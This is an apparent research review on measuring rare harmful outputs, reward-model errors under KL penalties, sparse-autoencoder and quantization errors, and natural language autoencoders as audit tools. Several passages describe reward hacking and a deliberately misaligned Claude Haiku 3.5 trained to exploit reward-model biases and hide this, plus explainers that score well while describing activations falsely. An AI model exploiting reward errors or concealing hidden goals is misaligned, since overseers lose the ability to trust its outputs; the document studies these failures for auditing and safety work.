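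0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 0.98 × ln 99 ≈ 4.5 nats

Its contribution to the average over all prompts is 4.5 / 10,000 = 0.00045 nats per answer. For answers of 100 tokens, this is 0.0000045 nats per token, about 1/300 of llama.cpp's figure of 0.0014 for the 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B. In a million requests, 100 would be of the dangerous kind, and the model would comply with about 99 of them instead of about 1. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including any of that kind.

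Developers can look for dangerous prompts and test them separately, but one answer per prompt is not enough, because the harmful answer may be rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five open models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without tricks to get around refusals. For each request, it compares the answer made of the most probable tokens with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

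| Model | Requests with a harmful most-probable answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the automated judge that labels the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. But the judge's errors cannot explain the whole column, because the figures for Phi-4 and Olmo are far below 63%.

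Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so they use importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model q, and correct for the alteration:

P(harm) = E_q[ p(answer) / q(answer) · harm(answer) ]

Here p is the original model's probability of writing the answer, and harm is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A harmful answer that the altered model writes 1,000 times as often as the original gets a weight of one thousandth. The altered model must be similar enough to the original that no single answer gets an enormous weight, so the researchers blend the two models' probabilities and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around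 0.0001.

The same study found that harmless-looking changes of wording shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases it was 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request in general. Angell and colleagues could predict the worst case among 70% of the paraphrases from the other 30%, but they split the paraphrases randomly, so both sets contained versions of the same requests. Real users' requests may differ much more from the ones in a test.

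*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of an altered one. The method generates many answers in parallel, each with a weight for the share of probability it represents. At intervals, it groups the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations or by a harm score. It then copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, but a poor choice makes it very noisy.

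On one story prompt with a 0.0012% chance of a toxic continuation, the better versions of Liu and colleagues' method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, but the standard deviation between runs was still larger than the probability itself. The method had a clearer advantage when they widened the definition of toxicity afterwards and reused the old samples. The importance-sampling estimate was then 58% too low, because a model altered to produce the original kind of harm may seldom produce the new kind. Most versions of their method stayed within about 3%.

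These probabilities are all for a fixed prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes them from the chance that a randomly drawn input produces a rare output. It samples activations instead of text because text is discrete and hard to vary gradually. A developer would need to run such estimates on both the original and the modified model to find a lost refusal like the one in the calculation above.

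### When a KL penalty does not contain reward errors

Pinsker's inequality uses KL divergence to limit how much the average score can differ between two policies, but only if scores have a fixed range, which reward models often lack. Developers still use a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the policy close to the base model, where they expect the reward model to be accurate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on whether U is heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that the probability of U exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Heavy-tailed errors can make U heavy-tailed even when V is light-tailed.

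The construction takes all answers with a reward above t and raises their total probability to c/t. Since each of them scores more than t, they contribute more than c to the average. The divergence from the base model is about

(c / t) · ln[ (c / t) / P(U > t) ]

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, 1% of the policy's answers have a reward above 1,000, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, 0.001% of its answers have a reward above 1,000,000, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e^−t, the KL divergence would be near 10 nats in both cases.

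So for any penalty weight, there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence. If V is light-tailed, these policies also have almost the same average true value as the base model, so the training objective can be very high even though the answers are barely better on average. Applying this result to language models assumes that a policy can represent any distribution over answers and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

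Kwa and colleagues also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit. Independence is a demanding condition, and a reward model can be correct on average without meeting it. In a variant of their example, V is normal with standard deviation 1, and X is normal with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then almost always come from answers with large errors, whose true value is at most 1, so demanding a still higher score does not lead to better answers.

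To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would make the construction work, since using the best one for 1% of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 and the KL divergence by 13 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors.

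Kwa and colleagues do not expect ordinary training to produce the low-divergence policies in the proof, since many other policies also score well. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. Capping the reward would prevent this failure, but a cap introduces its own errors when real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading. Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors are harmless or even useful.

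### How often trained models resemble the constructions

None of these proofs gives the probability that training produces a model like the one in its example. Nielsen and colleagues chose their permutation by hand, and training from random weights might rarely produce two such arrangements. In their tests on simple synthetic tasks, wider networks tended to be more similar to each other, both in log-likelihood variance distance and in their activations. However, the construction needs most tokens to have negligible probability, which is common in language.

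The one-rate world model is also far simpler than a network with billions of parameters, which could learn the success bit separately. Whether it does depends on its capacity, the data and the weight of that bit in the loss. The arithmetic for the rare prompt holds for any model, but it doesn't show whether compression or distillation tends to damage refusals more than other behavior.

Bad cases can also be more frequent in practice than in random testing. Reinforcement learning searches for answers with a high proxy reward, and an attacker searches for prompts that the model fails to refuse. Either search can find errors that a random sample of the same size would almost certainly miss.

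## Experiments with errors of equal size and different direction

The proofs use examples built by hand. To test whether real methods make errors of the harmful kind, researchers hold the size of the error fixed and vary its direction. For an activation h and its replacement ĥ, the size of the error is ε = ‖h − ĥ‖. Researchers draw a random unit vector u and form a second replacement, h + εu, which has the same squared error and therefore the same reconstruction score. They then run the rest of the model from each replacement and compare the KL divergences from the original output. Any difference between the two divergences must come from something other than the size of the error.

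### Reconstructions against random noise

Wes Gurnee ran this experiment in 2024 on GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates per activation, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and 2 million tokens of text. Most of the SAEs reconstructed the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result. Their reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as random points at the same distance from the original activation, depending on the layer. For SAEs that reconstructed only the output of an attention step, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Replacing that output is a much smaller intervention, since it changes only one layer's contribution to the residual stream.

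Gurnee tested whether the gap arose because SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length without changing its direction hardly changed the output, and stretching the reconstruction to the original's length made the divergence slightly larger. Gurnee also tested whether the gap came from errors at neighboring tokens resembling each other and adding up, while random errors partly cancel. When Gurnee replaced only the activation of the 32nd token in each text, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as a random point.

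The gap varied widely between tokens. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. The gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

One explanation is that SAEs miss features the model relies on. For example, GPT-2 uses about 20 directions to represent a token's position in the text, which is a lot for a method that describes each activation with a small number of features.

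The other explanation is that random noise is too mild a comparison. Suppose activations vary along only k of the 768 directions, and the later layers respond equally to those and ignore the rest. If the reconstruction error lies entirely within those k directions, all of its squared length affects the output, compared with an average of k/768 for random noise. For small errors the divergence grows with the squared error, so the reconstruction would cause 768/k times as much divergence. A ratio of 2.2 would correspond to about 350 directions, and a ratio of 4.5 to about 170. This calculation is crude, but it shows that the gap could arise even if the SAEs missed nothing of special importance.

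### Noise shaped like real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that noise spread evenly over all directions affected GPT-2 small much less than noise with the mean and covariance of real activations, which is concentrated in the directions where activations vary most. When they rotated a real activation toward a random target, the output barely changed for about the first 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution.

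Their tentative explanation is error correction. If a model stores more features than it has coordinates, the features interfere slightly, and later layers need some way to suppress small disturbances. Random noise spreads over many features and may stay below the threshold for suppression in each, while an error of the same length that falls on a few features can exceed it. If this is right, even an SAE that found exactly the model's features but got their strengths slightly wrong could do more damage than random noise.

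*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) describes a flaw in this comparison between directions. A step from an activation x toward a target t has the direction t − x, so it adds some of t and removes some of x. On average, removing x changed the output more than adding t did. Lee's online write-up of the experiments (2024) therefore uses the difference between two other activations as the baseline direction, taking either real activations or random ones with realistic covariance. Against these baselines, the divergence caused by SAE reconstructions was no longer unusually high, and in layer 6 it was nearly the same as for the random baseline. The match varied considerably between layers, for reasons that remained unclear. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result about directions.

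The better baseline makes the SAEs look less unusual, but their reconstructions still make the output diverge from the original as much as before. The follow-up shows that a typical error of the same length would do similar damage if it lay in the directions where real activations vary. In the residual stream, estimates of the damage based on evenly spread noise would still be too low by a factor of roughly two to four.

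Separate evidence suggests that SAEs leave something out. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE directions. These were more realistic when they imitated the statistics and geometry of real combinations, but they still lacked the plateaus.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to the SAE's errors on them. They used 150,000 activations to fit the map and 97,000 others to test it. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, compared with about 0% expected for independent noise, so the SAEs were consistently failing in certain directions. A similar linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the errors' squared length.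 Shrinkage was only part of the reason, because the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was around 0.5, and it would have been near 1 if the SAEs had only been shortening activations.

Systematic errors aren't necessarily especially harmful, though. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added back to the reconstruction either the linearly predictable part of the error or the remainder. Adding back either part recovered lost predictive performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, so size was a reasonable guide to damage for this division of the error.

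### Rounding errors against noise

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) applies the same design to activation quantization. In the controlled experiments, Sathyanarayanan and Xu round the residual stream at one layer, with a separate grid for each token, and test two abilities, induction and retrieval. Induction means copying the token that followed the current token's previous appearance. Retrieval means recalling the value paired earlier with a given key. The test texts are random tokens, so a model cannot guess the answers from its knowledge of language.

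The experiments compare the rounding error with two substitutes. The first is Gaussian noise with the same average squared size as the rounding error in every coordinate. The second, which is stricter, keeps the exact size of each error and chooses its sign at random. The figures below are fractions of the original accuracy, given as medians over four models and three depths.

| Change to the activation | Induction | Retrieval |
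|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.681 | 0.272 |
| Rounded to 3 bits | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian noise the size of the 3-bit error | 0.681 | 0.219 |
| 3-bit error with random signs | 0.695 | 0.188 |
| Rounded to 3 bits in a rotated basis | 0.980 | 0.694 |

The second and fourth rows have exactly the same squared error on every token. Rounding eliminated almost all induction, while the version with random signs left about 70% of it.

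The difference comes from small values. Rounding to a 3-bit grid turns every value below a sixth of the largest into zero, because the largest coordinate sets the step. Suppose a later layer adds up 100 small values that each contribute 1 to the sum. Rounding them all to zero reduces the sum from 100 to 0. If the errors keep their size but get random signs, the total squared error is still 100, but each contribution becomes either 0 or 2, and the sum usually stays within 10 or 20 of 100.

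Other variations support this account. As Sathyanarayanan and Xu randomized a growing share of the signs, induction accuracy rose steadily from 73% to 95% of its original level, pooled over several bit widths. At 4 bits, moving the errors to different tokens raised perplexity only a fifth as much as the original errors did, because an error that cancels one token's small values is just noise on another token.

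The precision at which induction accuracy collapses depends on the model. At 4 bits, Pythia 1.4B kept 1% of its induction accuracy and GPT-2 kept 93%. Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model in the study, kept 98% at 3 bits, but its accuracy collapsed at 2 bits.

### What perplexity detected

The collapse was visible in perplexity, whose median rose from 21.6 to 1,311 at 3 bits. The error with random signs reproduced less than 2% of that increase. Perplexity was less informative about moderate damage. In settings where it had risen by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, induction kept 96% of its original accuracy, but retrieval kept only 55%.

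Centered kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity between activations, was far less informative. It equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry, and it was still 0.916 in the most damaged setting, where perplexity was more than 7 million times its original value.

The residual-stream experiment is harsher than most practical quantization. Current methods often rotate an activation before rounding it and undo the rotation afterwards. The rotation multiplies the activation by a matrix that mixes its coordinates without changing its length. This spreads out the largest values, so the rounding step is smaller and fewer values become zero. In one type of layer input, 4-bit rounding without rotation set to zero values carrying 19% to 31% of the squared length, compared with 0.5% after a full rotation.

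When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the inputs of every layer to 4 bits after rotation, Gaussian noise of the same size as the rounding error did 0.81 to 1.21 times as much damage to induction. The match was looser on retrieval, where the noise did only about 60% as much damage in two of the five models. Size was still a much better predictor of damage than it had been without rotation. Stochastic rounding, which removes the systematic bias of ordinary rounding but roughly doubles the squared error, made every rotated model they tried it on worse.

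Rounding impaired recall of stored facts less than Gaussian noise of equal size did. At full precision, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 777 of 2,000 factual questions without access to a text. It lost 227 of those answers with rounding, 242 with the rounding error given random signs, and 506 with Gaussian noise. The noise more than doubled the number of lost answers compared with rounding, although perplexity was only about 1% higher (8.94 against 8.84). Random signs made little difference, which suggests that the way the error's size varied across coordinates and tokens mattered more. On Qwen3 1.7B, the gap between rounding and Gaussian noise was much smaller, with 211 and 247 lost answers respectively.

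When two quantization settings of the same model were compared, the one with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more factual accuracy in 33 of 34 pairs. But with the best-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10% to 23%. The models mainly lost obscure facts. They lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three models gave, and at most 19% of those that all of them gave. Ordinary text contains few obscure facts, so they have little influence on perplexity.

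Which of two errors is worse can depend on the output measure. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes in an activation's direction with changes in its length, in Pythia models. Changes in direction raised the loss by up to 42.9 times as much as changes in length, but changes in length did more harm to subject-verb agreement. Other model families behaved differently, so this pattern may be specific to Pythia.

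### Comparing the two sets of experiments

SAE errors and unrotated rounding errors both do more damage than simple noise of the same size, but the gap is much larger for rounding. Gurnee found that SAE errors produced at most 4.5 times the KL divergence of simple noise, and much of that gap disappeared when the noise had realistic covariance. For 3-bit rounding, Sathyanarayanan and Xu report a median perplexity 37 times that of matched noise across 12 models. The two ratios use different measures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

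Sathyanarayanan and Xu's quantization controls also do not include noise with the covariance of real activations, which mattered in the SAE experiments. Independent noise in each coordinate has no correlations between coordinates, and random signs erase any that were there. Noise with that covariance might do more damage than either control and close part of the gap.

Still, both literatures suggest that taking away something the model has computed is worse than adding an equal amount of something unrelated. Lee and Heimersheim found that a perturbation does more damage when it removes part of the original activation, and rounding small values to zero also removes part of it. Gurnee's test of length showed that shrinking the whole activation is an exception, probably because GPT-2 rescales activations before using them.

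### Evidence about causes and about outcomes

These experiments give good evidence about causes because the researchers make the change themselves and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Sathyanarayanan and Xu appropriately limit their conclusion to refuting the assumption that damage depends only on the squared error in each coordinate. Their results don't show that error size is unimportant, and after rotation it evidently mattered a lot.

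One attempt to reduce the damage by protecting the most important directions made it worse. Sathyanarayanan and Xu used a second-order approximation to estimate which directions most affect the loss, then gave those directions more bits and the rest fewer. At an average of 4 bits, induction accuracy fell to 11% of its original level, compared with 68% under plain rounding. Evidently, the directions that mattered most for predicting ordinary text were not the ones that induction depends on.

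These experiments are much weaker evidence about outcomes. Most measure next-token probabilities or the copying of random tokens, and none counts refusals or harmful answers. The comparison with noise is also a problem, because users never choose between a quantized model and one with Gaussian noise in its activations. If the noise is nearly harmless, a reconstruction could be four times as damaging without users noticing any change. Conversely, Llama 3.2 3B lost 227 correct answers to rounding, which was fewer than half as many as it lost to noise but still 29% of all it had answered correctly.

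## Reconstruction scores compared with what interpretability tools reveal

People who use an interpretability tool seldom run the model on the tool's reconstructions. They read a list of active features, or a description in English, and draw conclusions about the model from it. A reconstruction score helps them only if a higher score means that these conclusions are more accurate or more useful.

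### One direction can dominate the score

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Qwen2.5 7B. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance in the model's activations, but almost all of this variance lies along one direction. Outside that direction, they leave 33% of the variance unexplained.

In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. This direction comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early layers produce these values, which often depend little on the text, and later tokens attend heavily to those positions.

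Let w be this direction's share of the variance. Squared errors along perpendicular directions add up, so the fraction of variance unexplained, U, is a weighted average:

U_total = w · U_dominant + (1 − w) · U_rest

The SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost exactly, which makes the first term negligible and leaves

U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w)

In Qwen2.5 7B, the dominant direction's share of the total, w, is about 99.89%. This makes 1/(1 − w) about 890, so an unexplained 0.037% of the total equals 33% of the rest. An SAE that reconstructed the dominant direction perfectly and captured nothing else would score 99.89%, and the real SAE scores 99.963%, less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

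The problem depends on how researchers calculate the score. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation before encoding it. The error outside the dominant direction is 1.03 times the reported error when measured on the rescaled activations, but 10.9 times the reported error on the raw ones. Among other published SAEs, the median of this ratio was close to 1 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, which its developers had also left out of training.

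One SAE can have less error than another outside the dominant direction but more total error. Whitening rescales activations so that all directions vary about equally. On Qwen2.5 7B, an SAE trained this way had 39% less error outside the dominant direction than a standard SAE, but 2.4 times the total error. Someone choosing between the two by variance explained would pick the standard SAE, which captures less of what varies with the text.

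### Important features that do not recur

Researchers often look for features worth studying by setting one feature at a time to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features this way, then trained more SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. On average, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

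For example, suppose the dominant part of an activation is (10, 0). An SAE can rebuild it from one feature that points along (1, 0), with strength 10, or from two features that point along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), with strength 8.33 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Either way the squared error is zero. Many other combinations work equally well, so the random initialization determines which one the SAE learns. Setting the first of the two features to zero leaves (5, −6.67). The second coordinate should be 0, so the later layers receive a large false signal, which makes the feature look very important.

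Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that is perpendicular to the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. They also added a penalty on the total strength of the active features, which favors the single feature in the example (total 10) over the pair (total 16.7). On GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recurred between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the error outside the dominant direction (13.94% before, 13.87% after) barely changed. Two SAEs can therefore have almost the same reconstruction score even though only one gives a repeatable list of important features.

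Features can also keep changing after the reconstruction error has settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement between runs was still no better than between random sets of directions. Agreement then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

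Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models, and substituting the reconstructions did up to 44% less harm to the models' predictions. At tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs had used about 63 of their 64 active features for the dominant direction.

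But findings could be repeatable without better reconstruction. Delisle and Tan kept the original SAEs, so reconstruction was unchanged. When they excluded the features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, 77.5% to 96% of the top 50 features recurred.

Repeatable features aren't necessarily useful. In one test, Delisle and Tan selected five of the top 50 features and changed their values to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". With the standard SAEs, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B. After the remedy, it worked 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% of the time, respectively. Qwen2.5 7B had by far the largest improvement in reconstruction but the smallest improvement in this test. In another test, a simple classifier used 20 features to identify sentiment, topic or emotion, and the remedy changed its average accuracy by less than one percentage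 point in every model.

### Choosing features and SAEBench

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, October 2026) compares reconstruction error with the quality of a choice between combinations of features. The researchers remove various subsets of the most active features on a prompt and record how the model's behavior changes, for example its preference for the correct verb form. They fit a formula that adds up the features' separate effects, then use it to pick the combination it predicts is best from a held-out set. They measure the quality of that choice by its regret, which is the gap between the best combination and the one picked, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst.

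For six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, the rank correlation between reconstruction error and regret was 0.011, 0.005 and 0.028 on three behaviors, with 1,800 cases each. Reconstruction error was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the choice would be good.

The result is weaker evidence against reconstruction scores than it looks, because Ma and colleagues leave whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct in the activation, so the later layers are not affected by reconstruction error. Regret arises mainly because those layers are not linear, so the features' effects do not add up. Even a direct measure of this non-additivity had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with regret. The experiment does show that reconstruction leaves out how features interact, which people need to know when they combine them. For 16 published steering features in Llama 3.1 8B, ranking combinations by the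 sum of their features' separate effects gave a correlation of 0.59 with their actual ranking on exam questions. Including the interactions between pairs raised the correlation to 0.78.

SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) is a set of tests that covers more uses. It scores SAEs on detecting concepts, on separating features from one another and on how well a language model can explain those features. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, SAEs that reconstruct better for a given number of active features do not reliably do better on these tests. They also cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found that whitening improved concept detection even though it made reconstruction worse. Chanin (2026) reports noise in several SAE benchmark metrics, which may partly explain the weak relationship.

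### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

With an SAE, researchers have to work out what a feature means before they can ask whether a finding is true. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces English sentences, which people can compare with the text the model was processing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an NLA's verbalizer a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding. The verbalizer then describes the activation in four or five short passages, totaling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor works from this description and has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. A learned linear map converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction. All activations are scaled to length 1, so their original length doesn't affect the score.

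In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the lists. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions get a higher reward if the reconstructor can predict the activation from them with a lower squared error. The reconstructor continues to learn from the new descriptions, and a KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style. By the end, the NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

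The reward does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the first stage, descriptions degenerated into gibberish while the variance explained kept rising. Readability depends on the starting point and the penalty.

### More informative and mostly wrong

For three Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether another model could use the descriptions to answer questions about the text or predict the original model's behavior. Scores on these tests rose as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy in classifying texts rose from 83% to 86%. The writing got worse, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same. The Opus 4.6 NLA explained less variance than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the underlying models could explain that result.

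Accuracy fell as claims became more specific. The automated judge rejected about 36% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the theme of a text, 72% of its claims about named people or things, and 76% of its claims about details such as quotations. Most wrong claims were still related to the subject of the text. For a text on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

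*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports worse figures for open models. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a judge that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

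Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions better distinguished a text from a closely related one with a different answer, for example about who lent a book to whom. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, and its correlation with variance explained was between 0.78 and 0.96. Anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the score, so it is easy to read too much into correlations within a training run. Writing defects also account for half the index's weight. And a claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model, for example if it describes text the model predicts will come next.

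In one of their examples, the source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description variously gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the description correctly conveys that the text has just given someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames end in "-ell", like the real one.

Reconstruction scores slightly favor true claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, the scores fell more for true claims than for false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell which claims in a given description were true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found cases in which reconstruction depended on the wording of a claim whose content was false. This can happen because a wrong word that leads to the right activation scores as high as a correct one, as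 *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out.

### Finding a planted misalignment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a full investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the target using different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the target had knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

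Agents with an NLA could identify this root cause even without the target's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs did not reliably help agents, whichever other tools they had. The SAEs had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. NLAs did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because a search for "reward model" found the fictional study almost immediately. They also did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

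The NLA may not have gotten this information from the activations. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study, and some descriptions named the study. The hint would be useful to an auditor whatever its source, but this uncertainty makes the result weaker evidence that NLAs read activations accurately.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model has no such finding to guide the choice of layer.

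Mentions of terms related to reward models generally increased as the NLA trained, with an unexplained spike about halfway. By contrast, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes separate work in which reinforcement learning raised the variance explained while success at revealing implanted behaviors declined or fluctuated. Its author concluded that common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt account for much of the reconstruction quality. The version with the best reconstruction score might therefore not be the best one for audits.

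### Training from deliberately false descriptions

If reconstruction training made descriptions true, it would correct an NLA that starts from false ones. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses a replication on Qwen2.5 7B that tested this. The researchers used Anthropic's code and changed only the first-stage descriptions. They asked Claude to identify what a model would use to predict the next words, then write something related but false. For a text about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

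| Starting descriptions | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

A claim counts as implausible here if an AI judge did not consider it true of the text. By the end, the NLA that started from false descriptions scored almost as well on reconstruction as the normal NLA, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. For the normal NLA, 92.4% of claims were implausible, a higher share than before reinforcement learning.

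Reinforcement learning did remove some bad text. In another run, the researchers ended every starting description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Within 100 training steps, the sentence had disappeared from all of the NLA's descriptions. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without carrying any information. The false claims about textiles, however, varied with the text, so the reconstructor could learn from them.

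False text can carry information because the two halves of an NLA only need to use the same code. If the verbalizer always writes "Portugal" when the text is about Peru and "Japan" when it is about Chile, a reconstructor trained on these descriptions will learn to produce the Peru activation from the word "Portugal", and the squared error will be as low as with correct labels. The same holds for any one-to-one swap of descriptions that the reconstructor can learn.

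Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their parts. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording. But these tests would not detect the code in the example, because "Portugal" stays the same when translated into French.

A simpler explanation is that a few true statements were enough for reconstruction. Even when asked to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and that part of a description contributes most to reconstruction. When the researchers kept only the last paragraph of the usual starting descriptions, the resulting NLA explained 0.67 of the variance. If this is the main reason, the false claims mostly didn't matter. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two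 explanations, and both may be true.

The evidence comes from a single model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained on 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims were plausible, and such rates depend on the judge and its instructions. Lek and colleagues' judge found that the text supported about 16% of claims from an NLA on the same model, compared with 7.6% here. Nobody would choose false starting descriptions in practice, and Claude's falsehoods were designed to be related to the truth, which made a code easier to learn. NLAs for larger models also seem more accurate. The Opus 4.6 NLA explained only 61% of the variance, but its claims were right far more often than those of either Qwen NLA.

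Still, the experiment shows that, for this model, almost entirely false descriptions can score nearly 0.7. Researchers have to test separately whether an NLA's claims are true.

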